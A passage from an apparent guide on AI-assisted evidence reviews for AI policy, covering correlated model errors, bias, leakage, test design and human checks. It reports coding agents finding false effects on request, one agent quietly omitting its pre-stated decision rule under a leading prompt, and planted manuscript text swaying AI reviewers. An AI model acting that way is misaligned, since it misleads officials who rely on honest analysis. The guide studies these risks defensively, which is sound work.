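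The finished brief should keep the links between claims and their source passages, so that an official who doubts a sentence can open the passage without asking the team to find it again. Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that how much a summary omits matters less than whether a reader can recover what was omitted.

The Next Web's article on South Africa contains a sentence that shows why the fourth step is necessary. It says that a study in *Nature* found a potentially hallucinated citation in "2.6 per cent of academic papers published in 2025". *Nature* did print that figure, so the reference would pass a machine check. But the passage is about three computer science conferences, and it credits the result to other researchers. The first correction is to cite Sakai and colleagues, who did the study, and the second is to replace "academic papers"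 with the papers they examined. Their methods call for two more. They describe their count as a lower bound, and they warn that an unmatched reference may have come from a faulty database entry instead of an AI tool. The sentence then reads:

At least 2.6% of the 2025 papers at three language technology conferences (275 of 10,606) cited a work that researchers could not match to a real publication.

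Du also recommends writing down the claim that the evidence does not support, which here would be that AI invented references in 2.6% of all papers. The article then applies the 2.6% to about seven million publications and gets more than 110,000 with invalid references, but 2.6% of seven million is 182,000. The 110,000 comes from *Nature*'s separate sample, in which the rate was 1.6%. Redoing the multiplication would have shown that the article had combined two studies.

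## Errors that lean in one direction

A tool that makes few errors can mislead decision-makers more than one that makes many, if its errors lean in one direction. Suppose 25 equally weighted studies of labels on AI-written political messages have a true average effect of 4.5 points, and an agency will act only if the effect is above 5. One tool gets every study wrong by about a point, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. These errors mostly cancel, and the average is typically off by only 1 / √25 = 0.2 points. A second tool gets 20 studies exactly right and records the other 5 as 3 points too high. Its average is 4.5 + (5 × 3) / 25 = 5.1, so the agency acts when it shouldn't. Yet the second tool would rank higher on the share of correct entries, by 80% to 0%.

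Errors in one direction can also be harder to notice. Scattered errors make studies disagree, which gives reviewers a reason to look closer. A tool that added a point to every study's result wouldn't change how closely the studies agreed, and the summary might even list their agreement as a strength.

### What averaging can remove

When one rating is unreliable, the usual remedy is to average several. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose the errors of each of *n* judges have a standard deviation of *s*, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r* (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). The variance of the average is

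*s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*)

Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first. If *s* is 15 points on a 100-point scale, the standard deviation of the average (the square root of its variance) is as follows.

| Judges | Unrelated errors (*r* = 0) | Correlated errors (*r* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 12.4 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 11.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 11.6 |

At a correlation of 0.6, averaging five judges reduces error about as much as averaging one and a half independent ones, and another fifteen would barely help. Adding a person might help more. If a person's errors were as large as a model's but had a correlation of only 0.2 with them, the average of one model and that person would have a standard deviation of 11.6, the same as the average of an unlimited number of models. The 0.2 is invented, but the example shows why a team may gain more from adding one person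 than from adding several more models.

The formula covers errors that vary from paper to paper, such as when all the judges miss the same flaw in one study. Adding judges doesn't reduce a bias that is the same for every paper. If every judge scores papers 6 points too high, the average is also 6 points too high. More judges can even make the result more misleading. With 100 otherwise independent judges, the standard deviation of the average falls to 1.5, so the 95% range is about 3 points either side of a value that is wrong by 6.

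The same problem affects screening. Suppose two models each miss 5% of the relevant studies, and the team keeps any record that either one selects. If their misses are independent, the team loses 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the relevant studies. If the second model repeats 60% of the first one's misses, the team loses 0.05 × 0.60 = 3%. In the earlier example with two decisive studies, the chance of losing at least one would then rise from 0.5% to about 6%, above the 4% limit.

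To find out how well a pair of models will perform, a team therefore has to test them together rather than multiply their separate miss rates. The researchers who combined GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did this, so their 99.7% sensitivity already accounts for shared misses on their 736 records. The models' misses could overlap more in another field.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

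In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found that models' wrong answers were systematically correlated, and used the patterns to sort the models into groups. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

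Neither percentage can go into the calculations above. The 60% on Helm counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the share of one model's misses that another would repeat. The 60% in the screening example is an assumption.

A third test in the same study comes closer to measuring *r*. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from a human rating correlated at about 0.65. With that value, the average of five judges in the table would have a standard deviation of 12.7. But 0.65 is probably too high, because the researchers compared every model with the same human ratings. Whenever the person misjudged a résumé, all the models would seem to make the same error.

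More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave matching wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. Having the same developer added only 2 points. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared developer added 7, and a shared architecture added 8. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the Helm questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

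More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Weak models in the group could explain part of the vote's shortfall, but only if their errors were not independent. If 15 models made independent errors and each was right only 75% of the time, the majority would be right on about 98% of questions.

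Shared mistakes also make models unreliable at checking each other's work. When Kim, Garg and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, the grading model accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. As a result, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, though it understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A team that uses one model to check another's extraction will probably underestimate the error rate.

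### Famous names and polished writing

Correlated errors do the most damage when they favour the same kind of study or answer. Examples include the inflated ratings and overbroad summaries described earlier, and a preference for prestigious authors.

*Prestige over merit* (2025) reports an audit in which an LLM reviewed manuscripts with identical content but different author information. Revealing who the authors were lowered the share of manuscripts it recommended rejecting by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rejection rate, which implies an average of about 7%. Authors from less prestigious institutions received lower quality scores in every field, and women at those institutions faced a further penalty. The effect of prestige on the rejection rate was smaller and statistically fragile, so the evidence is stronger for scores than for decisions.

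In a review, this could lead to work from less well-known universities being given less weight or excluded more often. The effect on any one paper may be small, but it is in the same direction each time. A model might also favour evidence from a leading AI company for the same reason, though that is a guess based on results about academic institutions.

Writing style can have a similar effect. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. In other experiments, paraphrasing just the abstract raised scores across different papers and reviewers.

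These experiments show that authors could write to get better scores from a model, but not how many do. Klotzbücher and colleagues warn that authors may start doing this if editors rely on AI scores. The same could happen with policy evidence if authors knew that governments used AI to select it. Organisations with money for professional editing or repeated tests against a model would probably benefit most.

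### Answers that follow the request

The person asking the question can also bias the answer, as in the framing effects that Asher and others found. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run their own code, add to the risk because they can try dozens of versions of an analysis in the time a person needs for one.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) examined separately how framing affects an agent's numbers and how it affects the agent's conclusion. They gave two agents, Claude Code and Codex, survey data that 73 human teams had already analysed, and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times under each of three prompts. The table shows in how many of those runs the agent concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

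| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Casts the agent as a researcher who believes the hypothesis | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Asks for the defensible results that best fit the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The increases in the second row are small and could be due to chance. The third prompt had a very large effect on Claude Code's conclusions but hardly changed its estimates. The share of estimates that were negative and statistically significant rose from 19% to 26%, with overlapping confidence intervals, so someone who checked only the estimates would have found little wrong.

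Under the neutral prompt, half of Claude Code's conclusions quoted a rule it had written down before the analysis, such as requiring at least four of six results to be negative and significant. Under the third prompt, only 2 of 20 did. In most runs the agent had left the rule out of the plan or the conclusion rather than loosening it, and this omission made it easier to declare support.

An official who mentions a personal view may do little harm, but one who asks for "the evidence that supports a ban" is making a request much like the third prompt. The experiment used only one question and two agents, and Codex was barely affected by the third prompt, so a policy team shouldn't assume that its own tool will behave like either agent.

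Framing could also shift errors to one side without changing the overall error rate. Suppose an agent checks 100 published results, of which 80 are sound and 20 are not. With a neutral prompt, it correctly judges 72 of the sound results and 18 of the unsound ones. With a prompt that leads it to expect confirmation, those numbers become 78 and 12. Accuracy is 90% both times, so a team that looked only at the total would conclude that the second prompt was harmless, even though the agent now accepts 8 unsound results instead of 2.

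An agent can also lean towards finding an effect, whatever its direction. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. If the agents had fixed their analysis in advance, about 5% of the results should have been statistically significant. The actual shares ranged from 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) to 98%, with GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. In a review of 20 such analyses, at least half would probably report an effect that didn't exist. Those false effects might point in different directions and cancel out, unless the request also named the effect to look for.

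Some agents noticed the problem and adjusted their results for having run several tests. This didn't solve it, because they had also chosen which tests to count after seeing the data. On real data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna openly tried to limit its own search, but it was still 2.42 times as likely to choose an analysis when its result was significant.

### Invented studies and planted text

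The machine check of references described in the previous section confirms that a document exists, but not that anyone did the research it reports. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites a controlled test called BadScientist, in which AI agents wrote manuscripts without doing any real experiments and AI reviewers sometimes rated them favourably.

A few such papers could change a result. Suppose five genuine studies of labels each found an effect of 4 points, and someone posts three invented ones that each report 8. With equal weights, the average rises from 4 to (5 × 4 + 3 × 8) / 8 = 5.5, enough to make the agency act. Papers written only to lengthen a publication list might report effects in both directions, but those from someone with an interest in the decision would all point the same way. The experiment shows that AI reviewers can accept such papers, but it did not measure how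 many are in the literature on AI governance.

Retracted papers pose a related risk. A model may have learned a finding before the journal withdrew it, and copies of the paper often stay online without a notice. A script can use DOIs to check whether any included study has been retracted. Invented studies are harder to detect because they may look genuine. For each study that could change the answer, a person should look for the raw data, a registration or ethics approval that predates the results, and a named institution that can confirm the work took place. If the authors don't reply to questions in time, the team can recalculate the result without the study and report both figures.

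Authors can also manipulate an AI reviewer directly. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, 2026) found that text planted in a manuscript swayed three small, older models, and that stricter prompts did not reliably protect them.

### When a regulated company builds the reviewer

A team that reviews evidence on AI governance will often use a model from a company that the new rules would affect. In medicine, by contrast, drug companies don't usually build the tools that reviewers use to read their trials.

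Such a review might include Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), which reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists. Of these, 81% had tried AI chatbots in their research and 20% had adopted coding agents. If a team asked Claude to summarise the survey, Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, would have produced both the evidence and the summary.

A model could favour its developer without anyone intending it. Its training text may include a lot of the company's own writing, and the company decides how to train it to answer questions about the company and its rivals. The model could also lean against its developer if the company trained it to avoid any appearance of favouritism. These conjectures about causes don't show that any particular model softens criticism of its developer.

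Models can mark answers from the same company's models too generously. Kim, Garg and colleagues trace the inflated marks to mistakes the models share. This would happen even if the examining model had no information about who built the other one, so it isn't evidence of loyalty. Still, a team shouldn't use a company's model to score a test of that company's other models.

A lean in a summary would probably be subtle. The model might put a reassuring finding first, or write that a system passed 88% of its safety tests instead of saying that it failed 12%. A team could look for this with a small experiment:

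1. Take a dozen findings about AI companies and make a second copy of each in which a rival's name replaces the original.
2. Have models from three companies summarise both copies, which gives 72 summaries.
3. Remove the company names, shuffle the summaries and have a person rate how serious each problem sounds.

At two minutes per summary, the rating would take less than two and a half hours. If a model's summaries were milder only when the finding named its own developer, the team would have good reason not to use that model for findings about that developer. The test could miss this bias if the model recognised a famous incident despite the changed name. Twelve findings are also too few to reveal a small difference.

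Comparing models from different companies can reveal any bias a model has towards its own developer, but not a bias towards interests that all the companies share. If every model tended to describe regulation as expensive or premature, their agreement would look like independent confirmation. For claims about the costs and benefits of regulating AI companies, a person should therefore write the summary from the original passages, or at least choose which findings to include.

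### Human experts lean too

People also have interests and shared blind spots, so a lean in an AI tool isn't enough reason to prefer a human review. In the immigration data, teams whose members favoured tighter immigration policy found slightly more negative effects than neutral teams did (averages of −0.013 and −0.001 standard deviations, according to Alizadeh and colleagues), though the two groups were equally likely to conclude that the hypothesis was right. Telling the AI agents to hold a similar belief did not shift their estimates at all, so on this measure they did better than people.

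Peer review has similar problems. *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* cites reports of fraud and of bias towards high-income countries. In AI governance, experts may have worked for an AI company, received its funding or campaigned against it. Experts with the same training may also overlook the same things.

Human judgements may not be independent of the models. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews for the 2024 ICLR conference were AI-assisted. Those reviews often recommended higher scores than human-written ones. If researchers use such reviews as the human reference standard, an AI tool's apparent agreement with people will partly be agreement with other AI tools.

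A team can ask human experts to declare their interests and can choose experts who disagree. It can't easily do either with AI models, because their training is largely secret. Many teams may also use the same model, so its lean could affect all their reviews, while one person's lean would affect a single review.

A hiring simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues gives some idea of the effect. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so shared errors don't explain the whole difference. Similarly, several agencies could each commission an AI-assisted review and all miss the same study, and an official who compared the reviews would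 find that they agreed.

### What reduces a lean

Removing a misleading cue is safer than telling the model to ignore it. *Prestige over merit* calls for strict blinding, and software can delete the authors' names, institutions and acknowledgements before the model sees a paper. The Unjournal's pilot relied on an instruction instead, and Klotzbücher and colleagues did not test whether it worked. A system card is harder to mask because the product's name appears throughout, but the team can replace company and model names with letters. A model may still recognise well-known work. Someone also has to restore the names before judging conflicts of interest, which do affect how far to trust a study.

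To detect framing effects, the team can ask the question in both directions. For example, it might ask for evidence that labels make political messages less persuasive, and then, in a separate prompt, for evidence that they don't. If the two answers draw different conclusions from the same studies, the wording has influenced at least one of them. If they cite different studies, the team should put both sets through the same screening and appraisal. This check takes little effort, but it won't reveal a lean that both answers share.

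The results from Claude Code also suggest that, before the analysis, the team should write a rule for turning results into a conclusion, such as "recommend labels only if the combined effect exceeds 5 points". A person should then apply the rule to the finished table without relying on the model's wording. This leaves less freedom in choosing the conclusion but doesn't restrict the choice of analysis.

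For that second problem, Gunsilius and colleagues propose rerunning the agent on many random parts of the data. They compare how often it chooses the same analysis when the result looks favourable with how often it does so overall, and use the ratio to correct the p-value. With a ratio of 2.42, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes about 0.07. In simulations, the correction reduced the rate of false findings to about 5%. It requires many runs and an agent that behaves consistently, so it suits a few decisive analyses better than a whole review.

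*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a different safeguard for studies that use an LLM to label data. Researchers publish their prompts and analysis, then run them on the first suitable model released afterwards. They can't adjust the prompts to get the answer they want from a model that isn't available yet. However, a team with a deadline may not be able to wait for a release, and the new model may make the same mistakes as older ones.

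Using models from different developers helps only a little. In the résumé test, models from the same company had a correlation only about 0.02 higher than models from different companies, and the difference may have been chance. With five judges, removing that difference would lower the standard deviation of their average from 12.9 to 12.7. A mix of developers is still worthwhile for findings about the developers themselves, but it doesn't replace a human judge. Running one model repeatedly helps even less, because it averages out the random variation between runs but not the model's usual mistakes.

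A team can also have a model or a colleague argue against the draft conclusion. This may bring up a study the team dismissed too quickly or an explanation it hasn't considered. But an agent that can find support for a hypothesis on request can probably do the same for its opposite, so a persuasive counterargument isn't evidence that the draft is wrong. The team should treat it as a list of points to check against the sources.

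Some leans will remain, and the team can check whether they are large enough to change the decision. Suppose the combined effect is 3.9 points and the team thinks its tool may have raised it by up to 1 point. The true effect would then be between 2.9 and 3.9, so an agency that acts only above 5 would make the same decision. If the estimate were 5.4, the same lean could reverse the decision, and the team should state this beside the result in the brief.

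## Testing the workflow and placing the human checks

A tool's published accuracy is a poor guide to how it will do on a new review, because it was measured on other questions, often with an older model, and usually reported with too little detail for a reader to judge it. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 229 studies that had tested LLMs on 440 review tasks, such as screening and data extraction. They scored how completely the studies reported their methods, from 0 to 1. The mean was 0.52, but only 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for the protocol. Without this information, readers can't tell which model version produced a result or check whether the researchers changed their plan after seeing the data.

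For all but one of the 440 tasks, the researchers did not report locking the test set before they tuned their prompts. Some may have locked it without saying so. Lai and colleagues still rated 60.6% of their assessments as low risk, so a good rating for methods doesn't rule out this fault. For 47.5% of the tasks, the researchers claimed the model was ready for practical use, nearly always with qualifications.

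### How leakage inflates a score

A test has leakage when the answers have influenced the tool beforehand, which makes the tool look better than it is. The problem is older than LLMs. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites an investigation that found leakage and overoptimistic results in hundreds of machine learning papers.

Prompt tuning is one way a team can overstate a tool's sensitivity without being dishonest. Suppose a team writes 20 screening prompts, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, and tests them all on the same 50 relevant studies. Some prompts will do better than others by luck. If their mistakes are independent, the best one will score about 97% on average, so reporting that score would overstate the tool's sensitivity by about 7 percentage points. Real prompts tend to miss many of the same studies, which makes the overstatement smaller.

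A model's training data may also have included the answers. Researchers like to test on published reviews because the reviewers' decisions can serve as the reference standard, but if a model was trained after a review came out, its training data may include the review's list of included studies. Suppose a review includes 100 studies, and the model has memorized 60 of them from that list and finds 85% of the other 40. It gets 60 + 34 = 94 of the 100 studies, or 94%. On a new question with no published review, it would find only 85%. Test sets that researchers post online may also end up in training data. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), copies spread quickly through repositories and forums, and developers find it hard to keep them out of new training data.

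Outsiders can rarely check whether a model's training data included the material used to test it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) reports a test on 536 papers, some of which may have been in the models' training data, but OpenAI doesn't disclose which documents it used. A tester can give the model the first words of a distinctive sentence from the review used in the test and check whether it completes the sentence exactly. If it does, it has very likely memorised the text, but a model that fails may still have learned which studies the review included.

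It isn't clear how much training data inflates scores. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026) describes a check on 60 news documents, 27 of them newer than the models' training data. The models extracted data from the newer documents at least as accurately as from the older ones. But the newer documents were more uniform and easier to extract from, which could hide a small effect. Memory probably matters more in screening, because a model that remembers a review's list of included studies already has the answers. Among the 29 papers on LLM screening that Madeyski and colleagues examined, only one reported a retrospective test that used data published after the model's release.

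### A test on the team's own records

A team with a new question can avoid most of these problems by testing the tool on records from its own search. There is usually no published review that the model could have memorized, and the team can use separate records for tuning and testing.

1. Draw a random sample of records before running the tool on any of them.
2. Have two people label each record without seeing any AI output, and settle disagreements from the full text.
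3. Lock the labels in a dated file that whoever writes the prompts can't open. Write down the sensitivity the tool must reach and what the team will do if it falls short.
4. Tune the prompts on other records.
5. Run the final prompt once on the locked sample and report the result, whatever it is.

If the tool fails, the team can improve the prompt and try again, but it needs a new locked sample because it has seen the answers to the first. Madeyski and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to change the prompt or model and when to hand the work to people. The same design works for data extraction. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, the protocol for testing Claude Sonnet 4.6, describes a plan to tune the prompts on 10 trials and then freeze them for another 100.

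The labels need two people because one person makes too many mistakes. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* covers 329,332 decisions by 85 reviewers in 25 reviews. The reviewers were wrong in 10.76% of those decisions, and the error rate ranged from 5.76% to 21.11% depending on the clinical area and type of question. Settling disagreements from the full text helps because decisions on abstracts can vary substantially between teams, as *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI* notes.

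### How many records the test takes

To be 95% confident that the tool's sensitivity is at least 95%, the team can check that it keeps every relevant study in a sample containing 59 of them. If the true sensitivity were exactly 95%, the chance of keeping all *n* relevant studies would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59. If only 2% of records are relevant, the team must read about 59 / 0.02 = 2,950 records to find that many. At one minute per record, that takes each labeller about 49 hours.

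| Sensitivity to show | Relevant studies needed if the tool misses none | Records to read | Relevant studies needed if it misses one | Records to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 700 | 22 | 1,100 |
| 90% | 29 | 1,450 | 46 | 2,300 |
| 95% | 59 | 2,950 | 93 | 4,650 |
| 98% | 149 | 7,450 | 236 | 11,800 |

A good tool can easily fail this test. If its true sensitivity is 96.7%, the figure reported for otto-SR, it has about a 14% chance (0.967⁵⁹) of keeping all 59 studies. Even a tool with 99% sensitivity would pass only 55% of the time. A single miss among 59 therefore shows only that the sample is too small to confirm the tool is above the limit, not that the tool is below it.

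These figures assume a very large pool of relevant studies. If the search had returned only 200 relevant studies, keeping 47 out of 47 would be enough, but the team wouldn't know the total beforehand.

Madeyski and colleagues advise against calculations like this because abstracts are unlikely to be independent of one another. They suggest drawing many smaller samples from the labelled one and seeing how much the result varies. That doesn't help when the tool has missed nothing, since every smaller sample will also show 100% sensitivity. If the team picks its sample at random from its own search results, that justifies the calculation even when the abstracts resemble each other. But the result applies only to those search results, not to another question or next year's papers.

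### Checking what the tool rejected

Many teams instead run the tool first and then read a random sample of its exclusions. This takes much less work, but it can be falsely reassuring. In the earlier example of 10,000 records, otto-SR would find 193 of the 200 relevant studies and reject about 9,600 records. A team could read 300 of the rejected records and find nothing relevant.

When a random sample of *n* records contains no errors, the true error rate is below about 3 / *n* with 95% confidence. Here that limit is 3 / 300 = 1%. Even a 1% error rate across 9,600 records would mean 96 missed studies. The team has found 193, so the highest sensitivity it can claim with 95% confidence is about 193 / (193 + 96) = 67%.

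The tool in this example is much better than that, having missed only 7 studies, but a sample of 300 rejected records can't distinguish it well from a worse one. The sample would contain no missed studies about 80% of the time if the tool had missed 7, and about 22% of the time if it had missed 48.

To guarantee a sensitivity of 95%, the team would have to read about 2,300 of the rejected records without finding a relevant one. With 7 relevant studies among all the rejected records, the chance of finding none in those 2,300 is only about 15%. If the team does find some, it can add them to the review and estimate how many remain.

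The stopping rule described earlier, which compares the number of studies found with the number expected from a sample, has a similar weakness. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) calls it seriously flawed because it ignores chance variation in the sample. If the number expected from the sample were 200 and the tool found 210 relevant studies, the rule would give a sensitivity of 105%, above the possible maximum of 100%.

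Stricter methods use up much of the time that automation saves. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) describes one that samples the unread records at random and stops only when a statistical test shows that reviewers have probably found 95% of the relevant ones. It fell short of that target in 0.59% of trial runs, but it saved only 17% of the work on average.

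### When there is no time for a larger sample

A team with five hours can read 300 exclusions but not 2,300. It should still read the 300, because a sample of that size would probably expose a very bad screener. If the tool had missed 200 studies, the chance of finding none of them in the sample would be about 0.2%. The brief should then give the number of studies the tool could have missed as well as the error rate. "We found 193 studies and cannot rule out having missed up to 96" is more honest than "The error rate was below 1%" alone.

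The team can also check whether that many missed studies could change the decision. Suppose the 193 studies have equal weight and an average effect of 6 points, and the agency will act on anything above 5. If the tool missed 96 more, their average would have to be below 3 points to bring the overall average under 5. The team can then consider whether the tool was more likely to miss studies with small effects. For example, if it rejected reports with short or vague abstracts, it might have missed many studies that had no notable findings to put in an abstract.

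Testing the screener on studies that experts name takes only minutes. If it keeps 20 out of 20, the calculation above gives a sensitivity of at least 86%. That figure is probably too high, because experts tend to name well-known papers whose abstracts are easy to classify. A miss is more informative, because the team can check the model's stated reason and search for other records it rejected on the same grounds.

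If the team still isn't confident in the screening, it can tell the model to reject only records that clearly fail a criterion, then read the extra records the model keeps. It could also narrow the question until people can screen every record themselves. If the screening misses the stated sensitivity and the team reports the shortfall, the review may still be acceptable for a provisional decision, but probably not for one the agency can't reverse.

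### Where to spend the checking hours

Random samples measure how good a tool is, but they are an inefficient way to find its mistakes. In the example, 7 of the 9,600 rejected records are relevant studies, so an hour spent reading 60 random records would recover 0.04 relevant studies on average. If 5 of the 7 were among the 300 exclusions where the model's confidence was lowest, an hour spent on those would recover one study on average. Random reading would take about 23 hours to recover as many.

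Whether mistakes cluster like this depends on the model. The team can check the records it used for tuning to see whether most of the relevant studies that the model rejected were labelled "probably exclude" rather than "definitely exclude". If they weren't, the team should look for another pattern, such as missing abstracts or unfamiliar terms.

After screening, too, a check is worth more when the item is likely to be wrong, when a person is likely to notice the error, and when the error would change the decision. A study's country may be recorded wrongly more often than its standard error, but correcting it rarely changes the decision. To find the numbers that matter, the team can recalculate the result with each study's effect removed or reversed and see which changes move the result across the agency's limit.

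For a review with 40 hours available for checking, the plan might look like this.

| Check | Items | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusions the model was least sure about | 300 | 1 | 5 |
| Random exclusions | 300 | 1 | 5 |
| Numbers behind the main result, extracted again from the papers | 120 | 5 | 10 |
| Appraisal of the most influential studies | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Claims in the brief, compared with their sources | 60 | 4 | 4 |
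| Disagreements between people and the AI | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| Time held back for problems the checks reveal | | | 5 |

The last row matters because a check that finds a serious fault creates more work. If three of the 120 numbers come from the wrong time point, someone has to check all the others for the same mistake. A team that has allotted every hour in advance will be tempted to fix only those three.

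### Whether people catch the errors

A plan like this works only if the checkers notice mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a review, a checker might approve a wrong sample size or fail to notice that the model skipped an outcome reported in an appendix.

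The most relevant experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), used a task close to data extraction. Its 2,784 participants checked carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers controlled which figures were wrong. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply the right number for each error they flagged. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect.

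The participants were online workers with no stake in the figures, so reviewers who will put their names to a report may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four of those, and in the three of the nine with the weakest evidence of bias, the participants were experts doing tasks from their own work. That is encouraging for review teams, though the studies also differed in other ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

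It isn't certain that a deadline makes people more careless. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less.

Requiring people to approve each step may not be enough to make them check the AI's work. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, surveyed 63 people who had briefly used an AI review system with compulsory human checkpoints, and 22 (35%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. The survey measured what people said they would do, not how many errors they caught, but it suggests that some reviewers would approve a step just to move on.

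The best evidence from real reviews is Gartlehner and colleagues' trial of AI-assisted extraction, in which 9% of the data elements were still wrong after a person had checked them. To work out how many of the model's mistakes the checkers caught, we would also need the error rate before the check.

A team can plant errors to estimate what share its checker catches. Suppose the team changes 20 correct values in the extraction table and keeps a list of them. The checker catches 14 of the 20, or 70%, and also finds 35 genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were 35 / 0.70 = 50 in total, and 15 remain. With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is rough, and the number remaining could be from about 5 to 40. Some planted errors should be omissions, since those are harder to spot. The team must restore all 20 values afterwards, including the six the checker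 missed.

### Making the checks harder to skip

*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when they decide before they see the AI's recommendation. So for the 120 numbers in the plan above, the checker should extract each value from its source paper before seeing the model's value, then compare the two. This takes longer than approving a filled-in form, which is a reason to reserve it for numbers that could change the decision. For the rest, the checker can start from the AI's answer.

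According to the same paper, explanations can make matters worse by increasing people's reliance on AI, and they reduce it only when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A fluent paragraph on why a study meets the criteria may persuade the reader without making the decision easier to check. A quoted sentence with a link to the right page is safer because the checker can compare it with the paper in seconds.

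Beck and colleagues' results suggest that correcting a value should be as easy as approving it. If rejecting a value opens a form with five compulsory fields, checkers will reject fewer values. A better design lets them mark a value as wrong with one click and leaves the correction to a second person or a later session. The team might also give the most important checks to its most sceptical member.

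*A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* raises the concern that an AI ranking may also affect which records reviewers include, since a record near the top already looks promising. Shuffling the records and hiding the model's decisions helps when reviewers check a mixture of inclusions and exclusions.

Having two people check the same AI output is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between people can overstate quality when they have all seen the same suggestion. If both checkers start from the model's wrong number and let it stand, they will record perfect agreement. One of them should work from the paper without seeing the AI output.

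### The record to keep

Someone who doubts the result six months later should be able to find out which decisions a model made, which a person made, and what that person saw before deciding. The team can record most of this automatically if it sets up a log before screening begins.

| Record | What to save |
|---|---|
| Model | Developer, exact version, settings and dates of use |
| Prompts | The full text of every version, with the date the team froze the final one |
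| Test | The locked sample, its labels, the pass mark and the result, including failed attempts |
| Decisions | The model's answer, reason and supporting passage for every record and data field |
| Overrides | Who changed a decision, when, why, and whether they had seen the AI's answer first |
| Gaps | Records on which the model gave no answer, papers nobody could obtain, and items nobody checked |

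The team can also use this log to write the disclosure of AI use that RAISE and the joint position statement ask for.

The number of overrides can also show whether checking took place. If the locked test found that 7% of the model's extracted values were wrong, a person who checks 1,500 values should change about 105. If the log shows only 12 changes, either the papers were unusually easy or the checker was skimming, and a colleague should recheck a few dozen values to find out which. A very high number of overrides may mean that the checker is applying a criterion differently from how the prompt defines it.

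Madeyski and colleagues want researchers to release prompts, code and data so that others can verify the work. But once the team's labelled records are online, a later model may train on them, and the team can no longer use them as a clean test. The team can publish these records with the review and label fresh ones for the next test.

### Retesting when the model changes

A test result applies only to the model, prompt and settings that were tested. When a developer replaces the model, the team should repeat the test before using the new version for anything that could change the decision. Developers don't always announce changes. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* cites preliminary evidence that some of GPT-3.5's abilities changed from month to month within the same version.

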